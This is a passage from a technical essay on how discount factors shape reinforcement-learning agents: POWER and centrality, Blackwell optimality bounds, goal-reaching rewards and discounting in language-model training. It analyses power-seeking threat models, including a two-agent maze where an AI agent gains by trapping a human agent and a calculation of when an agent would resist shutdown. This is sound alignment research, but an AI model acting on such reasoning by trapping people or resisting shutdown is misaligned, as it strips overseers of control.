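The shortfall is (1−γ) times an average temporal distance, with one step subtracted from each distance because POWER does not count the present moment. A goal one step away therefore contributes as much as a goal in the current cell. The subtracted steps cancel when comparing two cells, so the difference in POWER is about (1−γ) times the difference in average distance. On the 3×3 grid, the average distance to the nine goals is 4/3 from the centre and 2 from a corner. At γ = 0.99, the approximate difference in POWER is 0.01 × 2/3 ≈ 0.0067, and the exact value is 0.0066.

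The 3×3 grid does not show POWER moving from junctions to the middle, since its centre is both the best-connected cell and the most central one. For that, the two roles have to belong to different cells, as in this small maze, which also has nine:

```
         Nook
          │
Nook ── Junction ── A ── B ── C ── D ── E
          │
         Nook
```

Junction has four neighbours and A has two, but A is closer to the far end of the corridor, and its distances to the other cells total 17, compared with 18 for Junction. At γ = 0.01, Junction has a POWER of 0.557 and A has 0.338. A's POWER overtakes Junction's at γ ≈ 0.81, and at γ = 0.99 A has 0.9900 and Junction has 0.9890. A rescaled heat map would show the peak moving into the corridor, but it would not show that Junction leads by 0.219 at γ = 0.01 while A leads by only 0.001 at γ = 0.99.

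Theorems from network theory show that this happens in general. Decay centrality scores a node by adding up δ^d over all other nodes, where d is the distance to each and δ is a number between 0 and 1. If δ = γ, POWER with a single random goal is (1 + decay centrality/γ)/n, so both measures rank cells identically. In *On Decay Centrality*, Tsakas (2016) proves that of any two nodes, the one with more neighbours scores higher when δ is small enough, and the one with the smaller total distance to all other nodes scores higher when δ is close enough to 1. The theorems cover connected networks whose links run both ways, which are the ones where the agent can undo every move in one step.

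Tsakas also gives a condition under which the ranking never changes. One node scores higher than another at every δ if it has at least as many nodes within k steps for every k, and more for some k. The centre of the 3×3 grid meets this condition against both edges and corners. Between the two extremes, no simple rule covers all networks. In simulations on random networks, Tsakas finds that the top-scoring node usually has the most neighbours when δ is below a threshold, which varies by network, and the smallest total distance to other nodes when δ is above it. Using 0.5 as the cut-off picks a good node most of the time, although it would be far from the actual threshold in the nine-cell maze above.

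The Gladstone mazes use uniformly distributed rewards in every cell, so these theorems do not apply to them directly, but a similar approximation does. Near γ = 1, the agent heads for the cell with the highest reward, and at each step it loses the difference between that reward and its current cell's reward. The shortfall in POWER is about (1−γ) times the average total loss along the route that minimizes it. A slightly longer route through high-reward cells can lose less reward than the shortest one, so average distance is a good but inexact guide to the pattern in the maze.

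### When a move cannot be undone

If one corner of the 3×3 grid becomes a pit that the agent can enter but never leave, POWER there is 1/9 at every γ, because the agent can reach only one of the nine goals from inside it. The centre's POWER is still (5 + 4γ)/9, because none of its shortest routes to other cells passes through a corner. The gap between them is 4(1 + γ)/9, which is 0.449 at γ = 0.01, 0.667 at 0.5 and 0.884 at 0.99. The pit's disadvantage nearly doubles over this range, whereas an ordinary corner's almost disappears.

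A higher γ does not let the agent wait out a permanent difference in POWER, but the difference does not have to grow with γ. With uniform rewards, Cabin's POWER is 1/2 and Fork's is 2/3 at every γ, so the gap between them is always 1/6.

Environments often contain both reversible and irreversible moves. Turner and colleagues mention a robot that crosses a room with a vase in it. If the robot walks to the wrong side of the room, it can walk back, and at high γ the detour reduces its POWER very little. If it breaks the vase, it loses every future in which the vase is intact.

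*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) makes the same distinction with a measure for single states. The reachability of a state is the optimal value when the only reward is a single 1 for arriving there. As γ approaches 1, this value approaches the highest possible probability of ever reaching the state. If a broken vase can't be mended, then after it breaks the limit is 1 for the far side of the room and 0 for the room with the vase intact. POWER behaves similarly because, with one random goal, it is an average of such terms.

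### Would farsighted agents compete for the centre?

The Gladstone experimenters suggest that the concentration of POWER at high γ may lead to competition, since farsighted agents that all value the same few states may come into conflict over them. The experimenters add that single-agent results can't settle the matter. The arithmetic above is another reason for caution.

At low γ, all junctions of the same kind have nearly equal POWER because only the number of neighbours counts. At high γ, differences in average distance separate them, and a few cells have the most POWER. Calling POWER "concentrated" in these cells can be misleading, because it becomes more evenly spread as γ rises and their share of the total does not grow.

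POWER is rescaled by (1−γ)/γ, which could hide how much reward is at stake. Without the rescaling, the centre's advantage over a corner on the 3×3 grid grows with γ, from 0.002 at γ = 0.01 to 0.21 at 0.5 and 0.65 at 0.99. But it levels off at 2/3 of a single step's reward, because an agent starting in the centre is on average 2/3 of a step closer to its goal. At γ = 0.99 the agent can expect a total reward of about 98 from either cell. It would have reason to take the centre if that caused no delay, but not to fight for it if the fight delayed it by even one step. Once the agent knows its goal, it has no reason to stay in the centre unless the goal is there.

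Harris and simonsdsuo tested the idea on the same maze with two agents, H (for a human) and A (for a powerful AI). Agent H learns its optimal policies first. The experimenters then fix those policies and let Agent A find its best response to each, because they assume an AI learns much faster than a human. The two agents' rewards are independent, but each agent's reward depends on both positions, so one agent's move changes the rewards facing the other.

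At γ = 0.1 the agents' interests conflict even though their goals are unrelated. In one comparison, Agent H's POWER is 0.680 when Agent A is in a corridor and 0.653 when Agent A is at a junction, which gives Agent A more options. Across all 961 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two agents' POWER is −0.54. At γ = 0.99 the correlation is only −0.32, though it should be more strongly negative than at γ = 0.1 if farsightedness by itself made agents compete.

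The picture changes when the two agents can't occupy the same cell:

| | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The new rule weakens the conflict between shortsighted agents. They get in each other's way when they are side by side, so both have less POWER there than apart. This reverses the ordering in the comparison above. Agent H now has a POWER of 0.640 with Agent A beside it in the corridor and 0.651 with Agent A at the junction.

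The maps show why the rule makes the conflict worse for farsighted agents. Agent A's POWER is highest when Agent H is in a dead-end corridor at the upper right and Agent A is two steps from blocking the exit. Agent H's POWER is much lower in that corridor than elsewhere. The experimenters report that signs of this blocking option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, but they do not show the data for the values in between.

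Agent A gains from being able to block Agent H's way back, which turns an ordinary dead end into something like the pit. This mechanism is different from competition over central cells. The two-agent results therefore support the narrower claim, compared with the original hint, that a high discount factor can make it worthwhile to trap another agent if the environment allows it.

The evidence is limited even for that claim. A correlation has no scale, so, like the rescaled colours, it doesn't show how large the differences in POWER are. Proposition 5.5 doesn't bound those differences here, because neither agent controls both positions and neither can be sure of restoring an earlier combination. The set-up also favours Agent A. Agent H's policies are fixed before Agent A starts to learn, so Agent H can't learn to stay out of the corridor.

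## How close to one the discount factor must be

The results for γ = 1 describe an agent with a γ below 1 only if raising its γ further would not change where it ends up. This can be true at almost any γ or only at values extremely close to 1, depending on the environment and the rewards.

### When the best action switches

In some environments the best action doesn't depend on γ. For example, if Start led directly to Cabin, Lake and Hill, the agent would always go to whichever had the highest reward and stay there. In the original example the agent switches from Cabin to Lake at γ = 0.5 because it can only reach Lake through Fork, which means accepting less reward at first to get more later.

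The earlier version of Turner and colleagues' paper gives the exact condition for deterministic environments. Pick two states that the agent can enter next, and call them Near and Far. The best action switches with γ under some reward function if and only if some such pair meets both of these requirements:

- From Far, the agent can step to a state (Prize) that it cannot step to from Near.
- Either the agent cannot step to Prize directly from its present state, or, once in Near, it can neither stay there nor step to Far.

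When the agent cannot reach Prize directly, a reward of 0.1 at Near, 1 at Prize and 0 everywhere else produces a switch. At very low γ the agent goes to Near, and by γ ≈ 0.115 at the latest it prefers Far. If the second requirement fails, the agent can step straight to Prize, and from Near it can stay or move on to Far. Whenever the path through Far is worth giving up a higher reward at Near, going directly to Prize is better still, so the agent never switches to Far.

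An agent's best choice can also switch back as γ rises. Suppose an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0 per step, or take a detour through three states with rewards of 4, −13 and 10 before returning. The detour is worth taking when 4 − 13γ + 10γ² is positive, which holds below γ = 0.5 and above γ = 0.8. An agent tested at 0.3 and 0.9 would take the detour both times, but at 0.6 it would stay at home.

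The values of two fixed policies can cross at most 2|S| − 1 times between γ = 0 and γ = 1, where |S| is the number of states. Each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ of degree at most |S|, so two policies have equal values at no more than 2|S| values of γ, unless they are equal everywhere. One of these is γ = 0, where only the present state's reward counts. For the five-state example the bound is nine, although the values of the routes from Start to Cabin and to Lake cross at most once. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the true maximum is |S| − 1.

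A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, and the values of any two cross at finitely many discount factors, so there is a last crossing below γ = 1. Above it, a policy that is optimal at one γ stays optimal at every higher one. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) builds on this argument, which goes back to David Blackwell's 1962 work.

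### Average-optimal, bias-optimal and Blackwell-optimal

The policies that remain optimal all the way up to γ = 1 are the Blackwell-optimal ones. They meet a stricter standard than average-optimal policies do. To see the difference, suppose an agent can take three routes to a resting place where the reward is 0 forever:

| Route | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total | Optimal in which sense |
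|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3 | 0 | 3 | Average |
| Late | 0 | 4 | 4 | Average, bias |
| Even | 2 | 2 | 4 | Average, bias, Blackwell |

All three routes have a long-run average reward of 0, so they are all average-optimal. A policy's bias is the total amount by which its rewards exceed its long-run average, which here is the sum of the rewards along the route. A bias-optimal policy has the highest bias among the average-optimal ones, which rules out Quick. Late and Even both have a bias of 4, but Even collects half of that reward one step sooner. Even is therefore better than Late at every γ between 0 and 1, and is the only Blackwell-optimal route.

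These standards correspond to parts of one formula. Near γ = 1, a policy's discounted value is its average reward divided by (1−γ), plus its bias, plus a remainder that goes to zero as γ approaches 1. Average optimality compares policies by the first term only. Bias optimality breaks ties using the second term, and Blackwell optimality breaks any remaining ties using the remainder.

Dewanto and Gallagher discuss a similar three-state example. They point out that the choice of standard is especially important for tasks that end in a permanent state with zero reward, because every policy that reaches that state has the same average reward.

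### The threshold and its worst cases

The Blackwell threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is also Blackwell-optimal. In the three-route example, Even beats Quick when 2 + 2γ is greater than 3, so the threshold is 0.5. The average-reward threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every optimal policy is also average-optimal. It is never higher than the Blackwell threshold, and here it is 0 because all three routes are average-optimal.

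The word "every" matters in this definition because, as Grand-Clément and Petrik stress, a Blackwell-optimal policy can tie for optimal with a policy that is not Blackwell-optimal. At γ = 0.5, for example, Even and Quick tie, so an algorithm that solves the problem at that discount factor could return either.

*Sharper Bounds on the Thresholds for Sensitive and Blackwell Optimality* (Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues, 2026) collects the known bounds on both thresholds and improves them. The results cover games in which one of two players controls each state, including the special case of a single agent. The bounds assume n states, integer rewards between −W and W, and transition probabilities that are fractions with a common denominator M.

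When transitions are random, an effective horizon of about 4W × M^(n−1) × C is provably always enough for Blackwell optimality, where C is the largest binomial coefficient for n + 1 items. Some environments need an effective horizon of at least (2W − 1) × M^(n−1), so exponential growth in n is unavoidable in the worst case.

With M = 2 and W = 1, the construction amounts to a coin-flipping game. The agent can do nothing, or accept a reward of −1 to start a series of flips. After k heads in a row, it reaches a state that gives a reward of 1 per step forever, but any tails sends it back to the beginning. An agent that keeps trying will eventually succeed, so only trying again after every failure is average-optimal. At a given γ, however, an attempt gives a reward of −1 now and, with probability 1/2^k, later rewards with a discounted value of γ^k/(1−γ).

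At γ = 0.99, the attempt is worthwhile if the agent needs six heads but not if it needs seven. If it needs ten, the attempt is worthwhile only with an effective horizon of at least about 1,030 steps. Twenty heads require a horizon of about a million steps, even though that environment has only 21 states.

In deterministic environments the required horizon grows more slowly, but still faster than any fixed power of n. With W held fixed, a horizon that grows like e^(a√n log n) always suffices for Blackwell optimality, while some environments need one that grows like e^(b(n log n)^(1/3)), where a and b are positive constants. The hard cases are loops of states like the detour with rewards of 4, −13 and 10. Its threshold is 0.8, the largest γ below 1 at which its polynomial, 4 − 13γ + 10γ², is zero. In loops with more states, the largest zero below 1 can be far closer to 1. Nobody has yet closed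 the gap between the two growth rates.

Average optimality in deterministic environments is much less demanding. Uri Zwick and Mike Paterson showed in 1996 that an effective horizon of 8Wn³ steps guarantees it. For 100 states (n) and rewards up to 10 (W), that is 80 million steps, or γ = 0.9999999875. Allamigeon and colleagues give a newer bound of 4W times the number of ways to choose three items from n + 1, which lowers the horizon to about 6.7 million steps.

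Both figures are worst-case guarantees, and neither shows that any environment needs such a long horizon. In the five-state example with rewards of 0.5 at Cabin and 1 at Lake, doubling the rewards makes them integers without changing any choice. The newer bound then guarantees average optimality at an effective horizon of about 160 steps, but the optimal policy actually switches at γ = 0.5, where the effective horizon is 2.

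### Why some rewards stay unsettled

The bounds need integer rewards because otherwise two rewards can be arbitrarily close together. Turner and colleagues show the consequence in an environment that works like the part of the example with Start, Cabin, Fork and Lake. Suppose Lake has a reward of 1, Fork 0 and Cabin slightly less than 1. Lake is better in the long run, but the agent goes to Cabin whenever Cabin's reward is greater than γ. A reward of 0.995 is enough at γ = 0.99, and a reward of 0.9995 is enough at γ = 0.999. So no single γ below 1 makes the agent choose the better long-run option for every reward function.

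With integer rewards, this contest is closest when Cabin has reward W − 1 and Lake has reward W, and the switch then happens at an effective horizon of exactly W. Any bound that covers all integer rewards must therefore grow with W.

Near-ties like this are rare when rewards are evenly spread and every destination is close. If all five rewards in the original example are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the best first move from Start changes as γ rises further toward 1 for only a fraction (1−γ)/3 of reward functions. That is 3.3% at γ = 0.9 and 0.33% at γ = 0.99.

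Turner and colleagues prove that this unsettled share falls to zero as γ approaches 1 in every finite environment, whatever the distribution over reward functions. Each reward function has only finitely many switches, so each is settled eventually. The proof gives no general rate, and the rate depends heavily on distance. Suppose Lake, with a reward of 1, is 100 steps farther away than Cabin, the extra steps pay nothing, and Cabin's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. The agent goes to Cabin if its reward is greater than γ^100, so the share still unsettled is much larger:

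| γ | Lake one step farther than Cabin | Lake 100 steps farther than Cabin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 63% |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% | 1% |

### The cost of a very high γ

Even if a higher γ is always safer in theory, limited numerical precision is one obstacle to setting it extremely close to 1. The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning round 0.9999999875, the γ for a horizon of 80 million steps, to exactly 1.

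Rounding can also hide the difference between policies. At γ = 1 − 10⁻⁹, Even is worth only two billionths more than Late. If the resting place gave a reward of 1 per step instead of 0, both values would be about a billion, and they would first differ around the nineteenth digit. A 64-bit floating-point number holds about sixteen digits, so the computed values would be equal and the computer might choose Late.

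Dewanto and Gallagher describe a paradox in which a γ very close to 1 should give a Blackwell-optimal policy, but in finite precision may give one that is only average-optimal or bias-optimal. In practice, γ has to be above the Blackwell threshold and below a ceiling that depends on the implementation. If an environment's threshold is above that ceiling, no γ is suitable.

A discount factor closer to one also requires more computation and data. Each round of value iteration is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error by a factor of γ, so the number of rounds needed grows at least in proportion to the effective horizon. For agents that have to learn without knowing the transition rule, Allamigeon and colleagues cite methods whose requirements grow with the cube of the effective horizon. Moving from γ = 0.99 to 0.999 then multiplies those requirements by about 1,000.

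A higher γ also adds noise to estimates of how to improve a policy, because they include random outcomes from further ahead. Dewanto and Gallagher tested different values of γ with Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action from experience. Learning was slower at higher γ, but lower γ led to policies with worse average reward.

### Discount factors in use

Commonly used discount factors are far below the values that carry worst-case guarantees. The value of 0.99 often used for simulated robots gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, compared with the 6.7 million steps that guarantee average optimality for 100 states and rewards up to 10. The general bounds therefore don't guarantee that such agents are farsighted enough, though they may be, because the actual threshold in their own environments may be low.

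Language models, by contrast, can be trained with γ = 1. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers train models to solve problems whose answers a program can check. Each step adds one token (a word or part of a word) to the text, and the model receives a reward of 1 at the end if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, the expected return is therefore the probability of answering correctly. The paper uses undiscounted training as its baseline and lowers γ slightly below 1 only to shorten the model's reasoning.

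A γ borrowed from robotics, such as 0.99 per token, would be a poor fit because it would multiply the reward for a correct answer after 1,000 tokens by about 0.00004. The model would gain far more from a quick guess with a small chance of being right. Setting γ to exactly 1 is safe here because the text has a maximum length and the reward comes only once, so the total stays finite.

This γ = 1 differs from the limit in Turner and colleagues' theorems. If every finished answer leads to the same end state with zero reward, every policy has an average reward of 0, and the theorems give no reason to expect one answer over another. A modeller could instead make each finished answer its own state and repeat its reward forever. The average reward would then equal the model's accuracy, and the theorems would apply to the choice among finished answers. Neither version's training objective includes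 anything that happens after the answer.

### From a theorem at γ = 1 to an agent trained at 0.99

Theorem 6.13 concerns average-optimal policies, so applying it to an agent with γ = 0.99 requires most of the relevant reward functions to be settled at that value. The limiting probabilities from Turner and colleagues' theory can be off at γ = 0.99 by at most the share of reward functions still unsettled. The error is small in the uniform five-state example, where going to Fork is best for 66.5% of reward functions at γ = 0.99 and 66.7% in the limit. But when Lake is 100 steps farther away than Cabin, going to Lake is best for only 37% of reward functions at γ = 0.99 and for all of them in the limit.

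The same calculation applies to shutdown. Suppose being off gives a reward of 0.5 per step, while avoiding shutdown gives no reward for k steps and then 1 per step. Avoiding shutdown is better when γ^k is greater than 0.5, so it can take at most 68 steps at γ = 0.99 and at most 692 at γ = 0.999. If being off gives no reward, avoiding shutdown is better however long it takes. Anyone arguing that an agent trained at 0.99 would resist shutdown therefore has to specify how long resistance takes and what the agent would give up in the meantime.

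A claim about how close to one the discount factor must be also has to include the length of a step. 100 steps last five seconds for a robot that acts 20 times a second, but more than three months for a program that makes one decision a day.

The γ used in training need not match the horizon of the trained agent's behaviour. If the Blackwell threshold is low, agents with very different discount factors behave identically. With rewards of 0.5 at Cabin and 1 at Lake, an optimal agent trained at γ = 0.6 has an effective horizon of 2.5 steps, yet it takes the same route as one with a horizon of a million steps.

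Rewards along the way have a similar effect. An agent trained at γ = 0.99 can complete a project that takes thousands of steps if each stage earns a reward soon enough. We therefore cannot infer an agent's discount factor from its behaviour alone, as Turner and colleagues' result on changing γ and the rewards together implies.

Designers who discount only to make training work may still care about the undiscounted total reward. If they train several agents and keep the one with the highest total, they are selecting for performance over the whole task, whatever γ they used in training.

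A trained agent can also plan less far ahead than its discount factor suggests. An agent trained at γ = 0.999 may never discover a reward 500 steps away. A language model trained at γ = 1 on single answers has received no reward for planning beyond them, but this does not determine how it will act on a project lasting weeks.

A more direct way to estimate an agent's horizon is to offer it a choice between a small reward soon and a larger one later, then lengthen the delay until it switches to the small one. If the agent is optimal, its rewards are known, and the options differ in no other way, the switching point determines γ. For example, an agent that takes a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 later only when the delay exceeds 69 steps has a γ of about 0.99. A trained network's switching point may also reflect what the network failed to learn, and may differ between kinds of task.

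## What a discounted goal-reaching value measures

In a deterministic environment, the optimal goal-conditioned value is γ^d, where d is the length of the shortest route. When outcomes are random, the value also depends on how likely the agent is to reach the goal. A fast policy that sometimes fails can then have a higher or lower value than a slow one that always succeeds, depending on γ.

### Arrival time and chance of arrival in one number

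If the only reward is 1 on first reaching the goal, a policy's value is the average of γ^T, where T is the number of steps taken to arrive, and a run that never arrives counts as 0. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teleporter that sends the agent to one of two places with equal probability. One place is one step from the goal and the other is ten, so the agent arrives after 2 or 11 steps, counting the teleport. The value is (γ² + γ^11)/2, which is 0.938 at γ = 0.99.

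A discounted goal-reaching value is the probability that the agent reaches the goal before the process stops, if the process stops with probability 1−γ after every step. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) uses this interpretation for problems where the agent can also fail permanently. Discounting adds a random deadline to the risk of permanent failure, and a lower γ makes that deadline earlier on average. This favours faster policies but can leave the agent only a small chance of reaching the goal in time.

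Because the value combines speed and success rate, very different policies can have the same value. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always reaches the goal after 22 steps has a value of about 0.80. So does a policy that reaches it after 5 steps in 84% of runs and never reaches it in the rest.

A high value guarantees a good chance of arriving soon. *SUN* (2026) proves that the probability of arriving within n steps is at least the value minus γ^(n+1), whether or not the environment is random. This holds because the value is an average over runs, to which a run that arrives within n steps contributes at most 1 and any other run at most γ^(n+1). With a value of 0.8 at γ = 0.99, the agent has at least a 43% chance of arriving within 99 steps. Dividing the bound by 1 − γ^(n+1) tightens it to 68%.

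### The expansion near γ = 1

Let p be the probability that the agent ever reaches the goal, and L the average hitting time over the runs that succeed. By the same approximation as for POWER, γ^n ≈ 1 − n(1−γ), successful runs contribute p × [1 − (1−γ)L] to the average. Failed runs contribute nothing, which gives

E[γ^T] ≈ p − (1−γ) × p × L.

The first term, p, is the probability of ever reaching the goal. The product p × L is the expected arrival time, with failed runs counted as zero. The time term vanishes as γ approaches 1. So when γ is close enough to 1, the policy with the higher p has the higher value, however slow it is, and if two policies have the same p, the faster one has the higher value.

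This also explains why the reachability measure in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* tends to the highest possible probability of arrival as γ approaches 1. The measure is the best achievable value, which cannot exceed that probability because γ^T is at most 1. It is also at least the value of any policy that attains that probability, and such a policy's value tends to the same probability.

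The approximation is accurate only when (1−γ) × L is small. For a goal that is certainly 100 steps away, it gives 0 at γ = 0.99, but the true value is 0.366. Ayoub and colleagues prove a version with an explicit error bound. If every run ends within H steps, the error is at most (1−γ)² × (H−1)(H−2)/2. For runs of up to 1,000 steps, this bound is 0.5 at γ = 0.999, which is too large to be useful, and 0.005 at γ = 0.9999.

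### A certain arrival against a gamble on time

Suppose an agent can take a route that always needs 10 steps, or a gamble that needs 1 step or 21 with equal probability. Both always reach the goal, but the gamble takes 11 steps on average. At γ = 0.9 the gamble still has a much higher value, 0.505 against 0.349. At γ = 0.99 the certain route has a slightly higher value, 0.904 against 0.900.

The gamble does well at γ = 0.9 because γ^t falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Arriving 9 steps early raises the value by 0.55, while arriving 11 steps late lowers it by only 0.24. If the gamble were between 1 step and 19, so that both routes took 10 steps on average, it would be better at every γ between 0 and 1.

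Near γ = 1, uncertainty in the arrival time raises the discounted value by about (1−γ)² times half the variance, and arriving one step later on average lowers it by about 1−γ. The gamble's arrival time has a variance of 100, so the two effects balance when 50 × (1−γ) = 1, at γ = 0.98. The exact balance point is within 0.0001 of that.

*Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience* (2020) studies choices where the prize is fixed and the payment date is random. Anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must be risk-seeking about the date, but almost all the subjects in the paper's incentivised experiment violated this. When two routes have the same average arrival time, the expected discounted reward is always higher for the less predictable one, so a designer who values punctuality won't get it from this reward.

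### A fast attempt against a certain one

Suppose one policy reaches the goal in 5 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise never does, while another always reaches it in 50 steps. Their values are 0.8γ^5 and γ^50. The fast policy has the higher value when γ^45 is below 0.8, which means γ below about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, the values are 0.76 for the fast policy and 0.61 for the slow one. At γ = 0.999, they are 0.80 and 0.95.

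In general, saving k steps justifies up to a 1 − γ^k risk of permanent failure. For the 45 steps in this example, the agent should accept a risk of up to 36% at γ = 0.99 and up to 4.4% at γ = 0.999. So an agent whose discount factor looks farsighted can still favour large, irreversible risks when the safe alternative takes many more steps. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. If the process does stop with probability 0.01 after every step, a slow policy is risky too, and the agent is right to accept the 36% risk.

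### Three ways to reward reaching a goal

A designer can give the reward of 1 on first arrival, a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, or a penalty of −1 for every step until arrival. In the deterministic case with a goal where the agent can stay, all three rank states identically. With random outcomes, or goals that the agent cannot hold, their limits differ:

| Reward | Value of a policy | Limit as γ approaches 1 |
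|---|---|---|
| 1 on first arrival | Average of γ^T | Chance of ever arriving |
| 1 per step at the goal, rescaled by (1−γ) | Discounted share of time at the goal | Long-run share of time at the goal |
| −1 per step until arrival | −(1 − average of γ^T)/(1−γ) | Minus the expected arrival time, or −∞ if the agent may never arrive |

For an optimal policy, the limits are the highest achievable chance of reaching the goal, the largest share of time there, and the shortest expected time to reach it.

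#### Time spent at the goal

*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) scales the per-step reward by (1−γ). The value is then the probability that the agent is at the goal when the process stops, if the stopping time is drawn from a geometric distribution with parameter 1−γ. With the arrival reward, the value is the probability that the agent has reached the goal by that time.

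These probabilities are equal if the agent stays at the goal forever after arriving. *GCHR* (2025) assumes this in order to interpret values as discounted chances of arrival. The probabilities differ for a robot that patrols four rooms in a loop and cannot stop. Its chance of ever reaching any given room is 1, but its long-run share of time there is 1/4.

*Learning Temporal Distances* (2024) relates the two quantities through the hitting time T, the number of steps the agent takes to first reach the goal. Under a fixed policy, the agent accumulates no time at the goal before step T, and from then on it accumulates time as if it had started there. Its discounted time at the goal is therefore the average of γ^T multiplied by the discounted time at the goal for an agent that starts there. The second factor does not depend on the starting state, so for a single goal state, the optimal values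 under both rewards rank starting states identically.

The arrival reward and the per-step reward can favour different behaviour when the goal covers several states. A robot whose task is to be on a platform might jump on and slide off the other side, or climb up slowly and stay. If both are certain to reach the platform, the arrival reward favours jumping at every γ, while the per-step reward favours climbing once γ is high enough.

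Fast arrival still helps if the agent is unlikely to leave again. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a lower bound on the expected number of steps at the goal in an episode of H steps. The bound is (1−q)(H−T), where T is the expected arrival time and q is the largest chance that the agent is outside the goal region at any single later step. The paper defines arrival time as an extended version of the hitting time, capped at H. With 100 steps, an average arrival at step 20 and q = 0.1, the agent spends at least 72 steps at the goal on average.

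#### A penalty per step

Without discounting, a penalty of −1 per step makes the value minus the expected number of steps to the goal. *Zero-Shot Offline Imitation Learning via Optimal Transport* (2024) therefore uses the negative of this value as a distance. But a run that never reaches the goal collects penalties forever, so any policy with a chance of failure has a value of minus infinity. If every policy can fail, they all have the same value, even if one fails in 1% of runs and another in 99%.

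*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes two remedies. A dead end is a state from which the agent cannot reach the goal. If dead ends are as bad as dying on Mount Everest, the agent should first maximise its chance of reaching the goal and then, among the policies that do so, choose the one with the lowest average cost over successful runs. If failure is less serious, like missing a concert after booking a cheap flight with a tight connection, the agent should minimise the total expected cost, including a finite penalty D for failure.

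Kolobov and colleagues prove that both remedies give the same optimal policies once D is large enough. With a smaller D, the remedies can disagree. In one example, one action costs 1 and succeeds half the time, and another costs 3 and always succeeds. At D = 4 both have an expected cost of 3, so an agent that minimises expected cost could choose either. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to set D, although D = 500 produced the right policies in all their benchmark problems.

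Discounting works much like this finite penalty. With a reward of −1 per step and γ below 1, a run that never arrives has a discounted return of −1/(1−γ), so the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), takes the place of D. In the choice between a fast attempt and certain arrival in 50 steps, if a failed attempt has a return of −(5 + D), certain arrival is better when D is above 225. With discounting, it is better when the effective horizon is above about 202.

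The discounted step penalty also ranks policies in exactly the same way as the arrival reward, at every γ below 1. Its value is the average of γ^T, minus 1, divided by (1−γ), and neither operation changes an ordering. The sizes of the values differ a great deal, though:

| | Arrival reward, γ = 0.99 | Step penalty, γ = 0.99 | Arrival reward, γ = 0.999 | Step penalty, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
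| 5 steps with probability 0.8, otherwise never | 0.76 | −23.9 | 0.80 | −204 |
| Always 50 steps | 0.61 | −39.5 | 0.95 | −48.8 |

As γ approaches 1, discounting reproduces the ordering that Kolobov and colleagues recommend for irrecoverable failures, which ignores the time spent in failed runs. A failed run earns no arrival reward, whether the agent fails at once or after a million steps. A designer may not want to ignore that time. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) describes an alternative criterion that also puts the chance of success first, but then counts the cost of failed runs up to the point where the goal becomes unreachable.

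### When it is optimal never to arrive

With a penalty of −1 on every step, reaching the goal is always better than not reaching it, because any run that ends has a smaller total penalty than an endless one. This no longer holds when the penalty varies between steps. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, prove that discounted penalties can make it optimal to circle forever even when the goal is reachable.

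Their example is a line of six states, numbered 0 to 5, with the goal at 5. At each step the agent moves one place left or right, and a step from state x carries a penalty of x + 1. Moving left at state 0 leaves the agent there. Walking from 0 to the goal gives a total penalty of 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15, with no penalty after that. Staying at 0 gives a penalty of 1 per step forever. Without discounting, the walk is better because the total penalty for staying is infinite.

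With discounting, staying forever has a discounted cost of only 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 this is 10, while the walk has a discounted cost of 11.4, so the optimal agent never leaves. It walks only when γ is above about 0.916.

The random-stopping reading helps explain this. At γ = 0.9, the agent can expect the process to end after ten steps whatever it does, and waiting for that carries a smaller expected penalty than walking. If nothing will actually stop the process, the agent waits indefinitely.

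Such failures can happen at ordinary values of γ. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of energy per step while resting, 10 per step while walking, and none once it reaches a dock 20 steps away. Walking to the dock is better than resting forever only if 10 × (1−γ^20) is less than 1, so γ must be above 0.9947. At the common setting of 0.99, an optimal robot never docks.

In a deterministic environment where every step before the goal has a positive cost, a discount factor is safe if its effective horizon is greater than the undiscounted cost of a route to the goal divided by the lowest cost per step. This means an effective horizon above 15 (γ above 0.933) for the line of six states and above 200 for the robot. Both thresholds are stricter than necessary, but a designer can calculate them without solving the problem.

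Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that a careful choice of discount factor can avoid the danger, but they prefer to drop discounting, use costs that correspond to real quantities such as time, energy or money, and let the agent terminate at the goal. This is good advice when the agent can be sure of reaching the goal. Otherwise, expected costs become infinite again, and the designer needs to penalize failure or give success strict priority.

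They also examine average cost per step as a replacement, where the agent receives a bonus and returns to the start each time it reaches the goal. The bonus must be large enough to make the trip worthwhile, which in the six-state example means at least 9. In environments with several routes, too large a bonus can make a short, higher-cost route optimal because the agent collects the bonus more often.

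### Discounting to shorten a model's reasoning

The same trade-off between speed and success applies to language models that reason before they answer, where each token of reasoning is a step and a correct answer is the goal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks for these models set γ to 1, and describes lower values as a largely unexplored way to control length.

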